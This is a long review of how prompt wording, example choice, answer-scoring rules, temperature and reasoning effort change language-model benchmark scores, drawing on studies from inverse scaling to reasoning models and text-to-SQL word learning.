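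Probability scoring may have lowered Qwen's score because the model normally reasons before answering. But on the 100 computer security questions in MMLU, Qwen scored 80% by probability and 57% by generation, so the method that gives the higher score can differ between tests, even for one model. These cases are extreme; across eight open models, the median difference between the methods was 2.8 points on RedSage-Bench and 5.5 points on the MMLU questions.

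Several of the largest errors came from simple faults in the test procedure. One benchmark limited replies to five tokens, below the 16-token minimum of the service that hosted GPT-5.4, so all 2,189 requests failed. The scoring program then searched the error messages for answer letters and gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a 16-token limit, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. Another prompt told models to reply in the form "ANSWER: X". Gemma-4 copied the X on 404 of 500 questions and scored 4.0%, compared with 95.2% in the standardised test.

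A scoring rule can also make a model look much better than it is. In one task, models matched descriptions of software vulnerabilities to standard codes. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's program left unreadable answers out of the total, so it reported 100%. Gemma-4's score is 0.2% if every question is counted, and it scored 70.9% on the standardised test.

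### When examples mainly teach the format

Berriche and colleagues also compared zero-shot, four-shot and chain-of-thought prompts on one structured task, identifying the attack techniques described in a text. The gap between a model's best and worst prompt reached 40 points, with a median of 7. The scoring program read only the last line of each reply, so a model that named the right techniques in its reasoning but omitted them from the last line would get no credit. A gap between prompts may therefore reflect where the models put their answers as well as how many techniques they found.

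An evaluator can separate the two effects by reporting how often replies follow the requested format alongside a score that ignores format errors. Rouzegar and Makrehchi (2025), in *The Impact of Role Design in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, did this for older models. On CommonsenseQA, only 24% of GPT-3.5's zero-shot replies were a single letter, as requested. All its replies were when three examples appeared as earlier turns in the conversation. F1, which they calculated after extracting the answer from each reply, rose only from 68 to 73. A program that accepted only a single letter could have marked at most 24% of the zero-shot replies correct, so the measured gain from the examples would have been roughly 50 points instead of 5.

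The presentation of the examples also mattered. GPT-3.5 followed the format only 20% of the time when all three examples were in a single message. For Llama 2 7B, presenting the examples as earlier turns raised compliance from 0% to 67% but lowered F1 from 19 to 9, so the model learned the answer format but got fewer answers right. GPT-4o already followed the format zero-shot, so better formatting can't explain why its F1 rose from 77 to 83 with examples.

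### What remains when a model judges the answers

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that models may be much less sensitive to prompts than earlier studies suggested, because scoring programs cause so much of the variation. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in wording, option labels and how they asked for the answer. They then compared conventional scoring with verdicts from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply and judged whether the reply meant the same as the answer.

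On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when Hua and colleagues compared probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005, or half a percentage point. The ranking of the models also became more stable. The table gives the average correlation between rankings under different templates, where 1 means the same order every time. The last column comes from human annotators, who marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates:

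| Benchmark | Correlation, conventional scoring | Correlation, judge | Same human verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The first three rows compare the same four open models under both kinds of scoring, and the MATH row covers all seven models.

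Hua and colleagues found that the judge's verdicts closely matched those of the human majority. On ARC-Challenge, replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the results, and using more than 100 templates instead of 12 also gave similar results. They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring rather than the models.

Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44.2% on ARC-Challenge in Su and colleagues' separator study, which compared probabilities, but 82.6% with Hua and colleagues' judge. The prompts differed too, and a cloze prompt in the separator study could account for much of the gap. Even so, a 38-point difference for one model on one benchmark is too large to ignore when reading claims about sensitivity that rest on probability scoring.

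The case is weaker for harder questions. On GPQA, using the judge raised the correlation for the four open models only to 0.50. The correlation reached 0.90 when Hua and colleagues included three commercial models, but this may mainly show that the stronger models stayed ahead of the weaker ones. For almost half the GPQA questions in the human check, Gemma 2 was right under some templates and wrong under others. A model that is partly guessing can have a steady average while many of its individual answers change.

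On the multiple-choice benchmarks, switching from probability scoring to a judge also meant that the models wrote full replies, which could include reasoning, instead of writing nothing. In the HELM experiments, asking for reasoning was enough by itself to narrow the spread between prompts. Scoring the judged replies with a good pattern search would show how much of the improvement came from letting the models write.

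The templates were different ways of asking the same questions, and none included information that the others lacked. Hua and colleagues' findings are a good reason to doubt that rewording an instruction will reveal much hidden ability in a recent model, but they don't apply to gains from adding annotation guidelines, database descriptions or labelled examples.

### When the format is part of the task

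A judge that looks only at meaning would probably accept "The Dutch embassy in Cairo (organisation)" in the embassy example, and so miss whether the answer follows the conventions that examples convey. This leniency is useful for testing whether a model can recognise organisations, but it hides important errors when the output must match an existing database.

Before using a judge, Berriche and colleagues reviewed all eight benchmarks and found that none was meant to test whether models follow an output format. They note that a benchmark meant to test this would need a different policy.

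Even on structured tasks, models make format errors that an evaluator should forgive. In one of the audited tasks, models rated a vulnerability's severity as a coded string. Primus-Merged sometimes gave the correct string and then continued with unrelated text. A scoring rule that looked for the string on the last line found nothing, while one that searched the whole reply found the right answer. Among replies where at least one rule found a string, the two rules gave different results in 30.4% of cases.

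Ordinary software can handle such cases without a judge. On MATH, it simplified the models' expressions and checked whether they were mathematically equivalent to the key, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. Running SQL queries and comparing their results is a similar approach. For entity labelling or parsing, a program could accept several layouts, convert them all to one form and then compare spans and labels strictly. It would not penalise a misplaced bracket but would still count a wrong boundary as an error.

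Which answers to accept depends partly on the task. In a test of attributing cyberattacks to known groups, Llama 3.3 answered "Transparent Tribe" where the key had "SideCopy", a related group. The model got 44% of the attributions right under strict scoring and 70% when related groups also earned credit. The crowd workers who reviewed GPT-3's relations accepted about half of those that an incomplete key had counted as wrong. An evaluator has to decide how to score such cases before asking a judge, because a judge told to look for the "same meaning" still can't tell whether a related answer is good enough.

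Hua and colleagues' argument therefore applies only partly to structured tasks. Better scoring can avoid penalizing layout errors, and perhaps a few convention errors that make no practical difference, such as writing "0" instead of "na" for a comma in the Arabic tagging task. But layout was not the main problem in that task, since dissimilar examples with the correct layout helped Qwen3 far less than randomly chosen ones.

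### Temperature and constrained output

Temperature can also change a score. At zero, a model always picks the most probable next token. For one benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, the published description specified a temperature of 1.0, but the released program left it unset, which in practice meant zero. Berriche and colleagues tried both. Eight of the ten models changed by three points or less, but Primus-Merged rose from 17.2% at zero to 57.2% at 1.0. At zero, it often continued the wording of the instructions instead of answering. Random sampling let it avoid this, so the 40-point gain is very weak evidence about its knowledge of cybersecurity.

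*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured the effects of randomness and output format together. Four open models from 2024 answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, five times under each of five sets of format instructions, which ranged from a plain answer to JSON, a data format that puts named values inside braces. For 42.3% of the combinations of model, question and format, the five answers were not all the same. Yet taking the majority answer instead of averaging all the attempts lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points on average, so repeating a test matters more for judging individual answers than for estimating an overall score.

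The format instructions had much larger effects. The index in Mehta's title is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across the five formats. Averaged over the benchmarks, it was 76.3 points for Microsoft's Phi-4, 55.4 for Gemma 2 9B, 22.1 for Mistral 7B and 2.4 for Qwen2.5 72B. When the prompt asked for JSON without extra markup, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with code-block markup. Mehta's program could parse only 2.8% of Phi-4's JSON replies, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%.

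Across all conditions, a ten-point fall in the share of readable replies was associated with a fall of about eight points in accuracy, after adjusting for the model, benchmark and format. Part of this relationship comes from the scoring, which counts unreadable replies as wrong. Mehta also limited every reply to 24 tokens (fewer than 20 English words), which is too short for most reasoning and put the format that asked for reasoning before the answer at a disadvantage.

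Developers can enforce a format instead of just requesting it. With constrained output, software blocks any next token that would make the reply invalid. If the reply had to be JSON with a single answer field, the software would stop Phi-4 from starting with code marks. Mehta recommends this approach for systems that need strict formats but did not test it, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy Phi-4 would have regained.

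Constraining a model's output can guarantee a valid format but not a correct answer. Nagar and colleagues constrained the output of their medical models, but zero-shot F1 for entities and their types stayed below 8. A constraint can also do harm if it forces the model to answer immediately, without first reasoning in writing. Constraints are more promising for preventing errors that the task's rules can exclude. In Arabic parsing, for instance, software could have stopped Gemini from adding words that were not in the sentence.

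### Asking about a sentence or measuring its probability

Better scoring can't help if the question doesn't draw on what the model has learned. Linguists sometimes test a model's grammar by asking it whether a sentence is acceptable. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this with measuring the probability the model gives the sentence. For the pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", the model passes the probability test if it gives the first sentence a higher probability. In the prompted versions, it must answer yes or no to whether one of them is a good English sentence, or choose the better one.

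Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Besides grammar, they tested how well the models predicted the last word of a sentence and chose the more plausible of two endings, such as whether an archer released an arrow or an interview. On these tasks, direct measurement generally gave results similar to or better than those from prompting. The less a prompt resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with direct measurement.

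Hu and Levy also scored the prompted versions by probability, comparing "Yes" with "No" or "1" with "2". They never had to interpret a written reply, so faulty answer extraction can't explain the difference between the prompted and direct results. A model can assign higher probability to grammatical sentences and still answer incorrectly when prompted to judge them. Hu and Levy therefore argue that a poor result from prompting is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a grammatical rule. They were responding partly to researchers who had drawn strong conclusions about language models from prompted judgements alone.

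The study used only zero-shot prompts, so it doesn't show whether including a few labelled judgements in the prompt would have closed the gap. Sentence probability also isn't the right measure for every purpose. For example, someone who wants a model to check essays needs its stated judgements to be accurate, whatever its probabilities imply.

The direct method has also become harder to use. OpenAI has stopped letting users look up the probability of text they choose in one of its GPT-3.5 models. In 2026, Berriche and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of their comparison of scoring methods because neither service supplied the necessary probabilities.

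## Reasoning models: when examples stop helping or do harm

Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and some developers test them without examples because examples can lower their scores. The usual advice for earlier models was to include examples. In 2022, adding a single example overturned evidence that larger models did worse than smaller ones on certain tasks.

### An older reversal

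That evidence came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 entries. In one, Redefine, the prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, such as setting π to 462, and the model must use the new meaning.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran these tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM, the largest with 540 billion weights. With the original prompts, larger models still did worse on four of the eleven tasks. The team then put one solved example, drawn at random from the same dataset, before each question. The table gives accuracy for three of those four tasks. Into the Unknown asks which of two facts would help answer a question, and Pattern Matching Suppression asks for a continuation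 that breaks a repeating pattern.

| Task | Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | Zero-shot | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine | One example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Into the Unknown | Zero-shot | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| Into the Unknown | One example | 49.3 | 50.8 | 24.3 | 47.9 |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | Zero-shot | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
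| Pattern Matching Suppression | One example | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 24.4 |

The downward trend on Redefine became flat. On the other three tasks it became U-shaped, with performance falling for medium-sized models and recovering for the largest. Wei and colleagues suggest that each prompt contains an easier distractor task, such as using the normal value of π. Small models can't do either task, medium-sized ones do the distractor task, and large ones can learn to avoid it. An example helps because its answer is right only for the intended task.

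Even with one example, the largest model scored below the 50% expected from guessing on Into the Unknown and Pattern Matching Suppression. Results also depended on the choice of example. When every Pattern Matching Suppression question came with the same handwritten example, the largest model scored 0.2%. Adding written reasoning to that example raised its score to 52.2%. Wei and colleagues pointed out that most users don't put examples in their prompts, so the zero-shot failures still mattered in practice.

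### Correct examples that mislead

In two of the winning tasks, the examples caused the failure. Hindsight Neglect gives the model ten examples that ask whether someone was right to take a bet. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He takes the bet and loses, and the correct answer is that he was wrong to take it. All ten answers are correct, but every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The examples are therefore consistent with judging a bet either by its odds or by its outcome.

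The test question separates the two rules. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. His expected gain was

$$0.06 \times 5 - 0.94 \times 50 = -46.70$$

dollars, so he decided wrongly too, but a model that judges by outcomes will answer that he was right. The 1B version of PaLM scored 46.7%, about what guessing would give. The 8B version scored 20.0%, so it had apparently learned the wrong rule from the examples. The 540B version scored 88.3%, and GPT-4 also did well. When Wei and colleagues added a solved item with written reasoning, the 8B version rose to 56.5% and the 62B version from 44.8% to 90.8%. The reasoning shows which rule produced the answer, which a bare "yes" or "no" can't do.

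In the other task, Repetitive Algebra, the model sees nine equations whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35, and must then solve another whose answer is 39. Some larger models did worse than smaller ones because they copied the most recent answer. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 got nearly all of these questions right, presumably because it could solve the equations instead of copying.

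These prompts show that a few-shot score can understate a model's ability, just as a zero-shot score can. But the contest's entrants designed them to mislead models, so they aren't evidence of how often ordinary examples do so.

### Mathematics problems where examples add nothing

Stronger models may not need examples to solve school mathematics problems. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using GSM8K and MATH and models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. These are not reasoning models, but every prompt asked them to reason step by step and use a markup command to put the final answer in a box.

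The team first found that some of the apparent benefit of examples came from faulty scoring. Common evaluation software takes the last number in a GSM8K reply as the answer, and often misread boxed answers. Examples ending in "So the answer is" led models to finish in a way the software could read. The examples still helped when the team blanked out the questions and solutions but kept this phrase, and scores fell back to the zero-shot level once they blanked out the phrase too.

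After the team corrected the scoring, prompts with eight examples did no better than prompts with none in most settings, whichever of seven methods the team used to select the examples. On MATH, nearly all the few-shot prompts did worse than the zero-shot one. Solutions written by stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, worked better as examples than the usual ones but only occasionally beat using no examples. Examples still clearly helped some weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B.

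Cheng and colleagues then corrupted the examples for three Qwen2.5 models by replacing half or all of the text with "XXX" or by shuffling the words. Accuracy barely changed in most settings, and the 72B model did as well or slightly better with half the text missing. They concluded that strong models tend to ignore examples and rely on the instruction.

The corruption tests show that the models didn't need the content of the examples, but the error counts suggest that "ignore" is too strong a word. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these were the same questions. Adding examples therefore changed the result on 183 of the 1,319 questions, helping about as often as it hurt. Any change to the prompt might have had a similar effect, but a model that ignored the examples would have made the same mistakes both times.

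### Worked reasoning that lowers scores

DeepSeek warned in its 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model, that few-shot prompts could harm performance, and it evaluated R1 without them. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models advises against chain-of-thought prompts. One possible explanation for the harm is that the standard examples were written for weaker models and hold stronger ones back. Wang, Liang and colleagues tested this in *From Harm to Help* (2025) by using much better examples.

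Their examples came from a collection of 114,000 problems with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems and put them in the prompt with the full reasoning. They tested three Qwen3 models and two distilled models, smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. The test questions came from GPQA and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

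Every model did worse with examples on both benchmarks, and more examples generally did more harm. One example lowered AIME scores by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered them by up to 35. On GPQA, the drops were 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three. The distilled models had learned from the same kind of reasoning as the examples used, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their lower scores.

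To find out where the harm arises, Wang and colleagues divided the model's work into two stages:

$$p(z, y \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D)$$

Examples can affect a model's reasoning, its answer or both. In one experiment, a model wrote its reasoning with one example in the prompt, then answered using only the question and that reasoning, with the example removed. It scored higher than with the ordinary one-example prompt but lower than zero-shot. Some of the harm therefore came from having the example present when the model answered, and the rest probably came from the example's effect on the reasoning.

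Wang and colleagues identified two faults in that reasoning. The first is copying from a problem that looks similar. One example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test question was about eight-digit numbers that use each of those digits once and are divisible by 22. The model wrote that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18, which they treat as a wrongly copied step.

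The statement is true. The digits total 36, and for the number to be divisible by 11, the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11. Since the total is even, the difference must be even too, so it is either 0 or at least 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits from this set add up to at most 26. The model may well have copied the step without justifying it, but the step did not itself make the answer wrong.

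The second fault is failing to transfer a useful method, and its illustration is more convincing. An example listed pairs of neighbouring items that could not both be chosen. The test question was about a row of chairs in which no three consecutive chairs could be chosen. The model instead ruled out any two neighbouring chairs, as in the example, and so solved a different problem.

### Turning examples into advice

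Wang and colleagues' remedy, Insight-to-Solve, keeps the example's solution away from the final reasoning. The model first notes how the example question differs from the test question. It then reads the example's solution and writes down which methods should carry over. Finally, it solves the test question using this advice, without seeing the example. In an extended version, the model also suggests improvements to its reasoning, checks them and applies them over several rounds.

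The table compares both versions on AIME 2025 with zero-shot prompting and with majority voting over several zero-shot answers. Voting over three answers uses the question about as many times as the basic method does, and voting over 32 uses it about as many times as the extended method.

| Model | Zero-shot | Insight-to-Solve | Three votes | Extended version | 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
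| Distilled 7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Distilled 14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

Insight-to-Solve beat zero-shot prompting for all three models, so the examples no longer did harm, but it is much less clear that they helped. The basic method beat a vote among three answers by 1.3 to 2.7 points, or two to four of the 150 answers given over five runs. A vote among 32 answers beat the extended version every time. On GPQA, the extended version beat the 32-answer vote by 2.7 points for the distilled 14B model, but the other two differences were half a point. Most of the improvement could have come from the extra computation, and voting doesn't require a collection of 114,000 solved problems.

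### A study in which one example did best

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion with models from the same distilled family. The table shows their accuracy on AIME 2024:

| Examples | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| One | 13.3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 56.7 |
| Two | 3.3 | 10.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| Four | 6.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 | 43.3 |

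One example was best or tied for best at every size. Ge and colleagues concluded that reasoning models still benefit from examples, and that a single clear one works better than several.

The zero-shot scores in this table are suspiciously low. The distilled 7B model scored 6.7% here, but 42.0% when Wang and colleagues tested it without examples on the next year's competition. The questions differ, but a gap of 35 points suggests a problem with the set-up. Ge and colleagues' zero-shot prompt consisted of the word "Question", the problem and the word "Answer", and they set the temperature to zero. On MATH, many replies to this prompt contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. On AIME, the 7B model produced phrases like "Wait" an average of 435 times per problem, which suggests that it was stuck in a loop. Adding five examples cut the 32B model's average from 414 such phrases to fewer than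 three.

The results for another model in the study support this interpretation. The distilled 8B model is based on Llama, and its prompt used the conversational labels "User" and "Assistant". It scored 36.7% on AIME without examples, far more than the 32B model, and five examples lowered its score to 23.3%. Examples also lowered its scores on three of the other five datasets. The drop on AIME is only four problems, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Examples helped most where the zero-shot prompt had failed to get the model reasoning normally, which is a reason to fix the prompt before counting the gain as in-context learning.

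### Base models and the length of the reasoning shown

Base models have had no training in following instructions, so they may need examples more. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, Yandex's Alice AI Team (2026) found that base models' scores were particularly sensitive to the reasoning shown in the examples. On 500 problems from MATH, longer reasoning in the examples generally raised scores, although the effect varied between models. For harder problems, the team dropped the examples because including them could limit how long a model reasoned.

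The team's results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, show how much base models differ. The table gives the percentage solved in one attempt:

| Base model | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4 | 34.7 |

The three models scored nearly the same with one example but were almost 26 points apart without examples. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored 38.1% with an example, but its zero-shot reasoning scores stayed close to zero in every setting the team tried. The Alice model did well without examples, possibly because its training ended with a stage devoted to reasoning. The one-shot and zero-shot scores aren't directly comparable, because the team used a temperature of 0 with the example and 1.0 without it. Even so, the results make it hard to give one rule for all base models.

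### Whether the findings extend to structured tasks

Most of the evidence against examples comes from mathematics, where the rules for a correct answer are public. A model that has learned algebra doesn't need an example of what counts as solving an equation. In tagging or entity labelling, however, examples show the annotators' conventions, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both made large gains from examples on these tasks in Arabic.

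Copying is also more likely to be right in tagging than in mathematics, because a word often has the same tag in two sentences, while two problems that share a phrase often have different intermediate results. The Arabic examples contained only sentences and their analyses, whereas Wang and colleagues' examples contained long reasoning. The results from Wang and colleagues therefore concern the effect of showing reasoning models someone else's reasoning, and may not apply to short input-output pairs.

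A broader survey of results gives some support for treating the tasks separately. Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, used GPT-4o to extract 18,127 results from 1,737 papers. They compared few-shot and zero-shot scores from the same table, with the model, dataset and prompting method unchanged. Examples brought substantial gains in coding and in tasks involving images or sound, but only modest gains in mathematics. Coding, like structured language tasks, requires output that follows strict rules, though the rules of a programming language are much better known than those of a treebank.

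Park and colleagues also found that structured prediction, which includes entity labelling, accounted for 12.6% of the cases in which examples lowered scores. The figure is a share of those cases, not the rate at which examples lower scores on structured tasks. If structured tasks made up a fifth of all the comparisons, for instance, they would be under-represented among those cases. The analysis covers GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and deliberately excludes reasoning models, so it can't show whether the pattern still holds for them.

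Two studies from late 2026 examined how many examples to use, but neither tested a reasoning model. In October, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini 200 questions from each of six datasets. They used either a fixed list of up to 300 examples or the five most similar examples from a pool of the same size:

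| Dataset | Zero-shot | 100 fixed | 200 fixed | 300 fixed | Five from a pool of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 54.5 | 62.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 | 66.0 |
| Logical fallacies | 78.0 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Fact checking | 80.5 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 90.0 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.0 | 87.5 |
| Average of all six | 74.5 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 78.3 |

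Examples slightly lowered the score when the passage already contained the answer. Elsewhere the gains were mostly modest, and 300 fixed examples were no better on average than 100. Krazius and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, but they compared only the best setup for each dataset with the second best, so their tests can't show whether examples beat a zero-shot prompt. With 200 examples, the model answered 40 more of the 1,200 questions correctly than with none.

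The large gain in elementary mathematics appears to contradict Cheng and colleagues' findings. The difference in prompts may explain this, since GPT-4o-mini had to give only the chosen option, while Cheng and colleagues always asked for reasoning. Examples might partly make up for the reasoning that the prompt forbids. If so, allowing the model to reason would be the more obvious improvement.

The November study *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five small open models on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence entails another. The models received up to 15 examples, in ten random selections. Llama 3.1 8B did best with a single example on all three datasets, while Gemma 2 9B did best with 10 or 15. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, the highest score came from a prompt with at least one example, but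 this was more likely to happen by chance because the study compared many few-shot prompts with one zero-shot prompt.

Testing a model with only a few examples can underestimate how well it would do with more. On MNLI, which has three labels, Phi-4-mini gave nearly every item the same label when the prompt had up to five examples. With 15, it reached 80.7% accuracy, almost the same as Gemma 2, which is more than twice its size.

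Labelling tasks may offer more for examples to teach, but the label of a single example could also bias a model's answers. Without examples, Llama 3.1 would have had to change about 14% of its MNLI answers to match the answer key's label frequencies. After one "entailment" example, the figure was under 1%, but after one "neutral" example it was about 30%.

### Reasoning effort

Developers of reasoning models often let users set the reasoning effort, for example to low, medium or high, which influences how much the model writes before it answers, so two evaluators using identical prompts can run very different tests. In OpenAI's results, high effort raised o3-mini's GPQA score by almost ten points, more than any effect of examples that Wang and colleagues measured on that benchmark. GPT-5's low score on logical formulas came from minimal effort.

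Reasoning effort matters less when the model lacks information. In the disease-labelling experiments, GPT-5 gained far more from being given the annotation manual than from reasoning at greater length. More reasoning can help a model apply a convention across a complicated sentence, but the model can't work out an arbitrary convention that the prompt leaves out.

Adding brief examples can also act like turning down a model's reasoning effort. When Ge and colleagues put five worked solutions in the prompt, many of the correct MATH answers used only about 100 tokens of reasoning, apparently because the models imitated the short solutions they had seen. Reasoning this briefly could be harmless on an easy problem but hurt accuracy on a hard one, which is why the Alice AI Team left examples out of its hardest tests.

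A limit on the length of replies can produce the opposite result. Ge and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens on their easier datasets, and an answer that ran past the limit would probably have been marked wrong. Examples that shorten the reasoning would therefore raise the score even if the model learned nothing about mathematics from them.

Longer reasoning is not always better, either. Ge and colleagues found that accuracy fell once replies grew beyond a certain length. But models write more when a problem is hard, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the errors. The voting results are better evidence that more computation helps, because they compare accuracy on the same questions. The distilled 14B model gained 12 points on AIME from 32 attempts per problem, with no examples and no change to the prompt.

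## Tests where the prompt must teach something new

Examples often add little in mathematics because strong models already know the rules. To test whether a model can learn from a prompt, an evaluator needs tasks whose rules the model can't know in advance. On CL-bench, a 2026 benchmark built for this purpose, the best of ten leading models solved only 23.7% of the tasks, although every prompt contained all the necessary information. Twelve methods for making better use of the prompt hardly changed the score. Having the model write out the prompt's rules before answering did help, but the model still failed most tasks.

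### Recognising a task or learning it

When examples in the prompt improve a model's score, the model may have learned the task from them or only recognised a task it learned in training, as Brown and colleagues noted for GPT-3. Film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", for instance, may only show the model which words to answer with.

Researchers separate the two explanations by changing the labels in the examples:

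| Labels in the examples | Label for "A delightful film" | What doing well requires |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | Recognising the task or learning it |
| Random | positive or negative, by chance | Recognising the task |
| Reversed | negative | Learning a rule that contradicts training |
| Arbitrary symbols | foo | Learning what each symbol stands for |

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompt examples with random ones and tested 12 models, including GPT-3. Accuracy typically fell by no more than five points. The examples still helped because they showed the possible answers, the kind of text and the layout. The models could therefore get most of the gain by recognizing a familiar task, but the experiment can't show whether they could have learned an unfamiliar one.

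Jerry Wei and colleagues tested reversed labels in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). Small models mostly kept giving the original labels. The largest often followed the reversed ones, so their accuracy against the original labels fell well below chance. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan, Gao and colleagues compared random labels with arbitrary symbols. As models grew or received more examples, accuracy changed little with random labels but rose with symbols. Even small models therefore seem to recognize a familiar task easily, while learning a new labeling from the prompt seems to depend on model size and on having enough examples.

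In the part-of-speech experiment by Blevins and colleagues, a model did fairly well with arbitrary numbers as labels, which fits this account. But the model had already learned what nouns and verbs were, so it only had to learn new names for them from the prompt.

All of these experiments used models released by early 2023, so they show what a gain from examples can mean, but not how current models would behave. Newer models still sometimes give familiar answers instead of the ones the prompt supports. In 2026, for example, a text-to-SQL model did not use the background notes it was given.

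### New meanings for words

A company might call anyone who earns more than 30,000 "overpaid". A model asked for the overpaid employees who joined after 1 April 1995 should then write this query:

```sql
SELECT * FROM employees
WHERE salary > 30000 AND hire_date > '1995-04-01'
```

Knowing SQL doesn't help the model find the figure of 30,000, which has to come from the prompt. In *MAGNIFICO*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023) used questions like this to compare teaching a word by description with teaching it by example. They adapted text-to-SQL questions from Spider into 1,523 distinct items with 24 new meanings. For most meanings, they tried three kinds of word: a plausible one such as "overpaid", a random string of letters, and a word whose usual sense conflicts with the new one.

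Every prompt included the database schema and three rows from each table. One version didn't explain the new word, another described it in one line, and a third gave five examples of questions and queries that used it. Each item also had a plain version that stated the meaning outright, such as "employees with a salary above 30,000". This allowed the team to separate learning the word from writing SQL:

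$$\text{relative performance} = \min\left(\frac{A_{\text{new word}}}{A_{\text{plain}}},\, 1\right) \times 100$$

Here *A* is execution accuracy. A model that correctly answers 60% of the plain questions and 48% of the new-word questions has a relative performance of 80. A model that is better or worse at SQL gets the same score if its accuracy falls by the same proportion.

All the models in the main comparison did well with five examples. A one-line description worked about as well for the larger models, but LLaMA 7B, the smallest, struggled with it. Instruction-tuned models often learned much more from descriptions than their base models did. An evaluator who gave a small base model only a description would therefore underestimate what it could learn.

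Patel and colleagues also hid the description near the start of a conversation at least 2,000 tokens long. The table gives relative performance on eight of the meanings:

| Where the prompt gives the meaning | StarCoder, plausible word | StarCoder, random letters | GPT-3.5, plausible word | GPT-3.5, random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line description | 79.4 | 80.7 | 91.5 | 86.0 |
| Long conversation | 68.9 | 80.6 | 84.9 | 87.6 |

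The conversation made plausible words harder but had little effect on random strings. Patel and colleagues suggest that a remark about an ordinary word seems normal, so the models may give it less weight. Both models also did better when the explanation came near the end of the prompt.

Questions with two new words were much harder for every model, and only GPT-3.5 and StarCoder scored much above zero. When the new words were random strings, models did better with descriptions of the words than with separate examples of each, which never showed the two words together. Models had similar difficulty combining known operations in other semantic parsing tests.

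The random strings are the cleaner test of learning, because a model may guess what some of the plausible words mean. "Runner-up", for instance, stood for the second-highest value. But even a random string usually named an operation the model could already perform, such as finding a minimum or filtering by salary, so the model had to learn only the new name, as in the symbol experiments.

### New knowledge in the prompt

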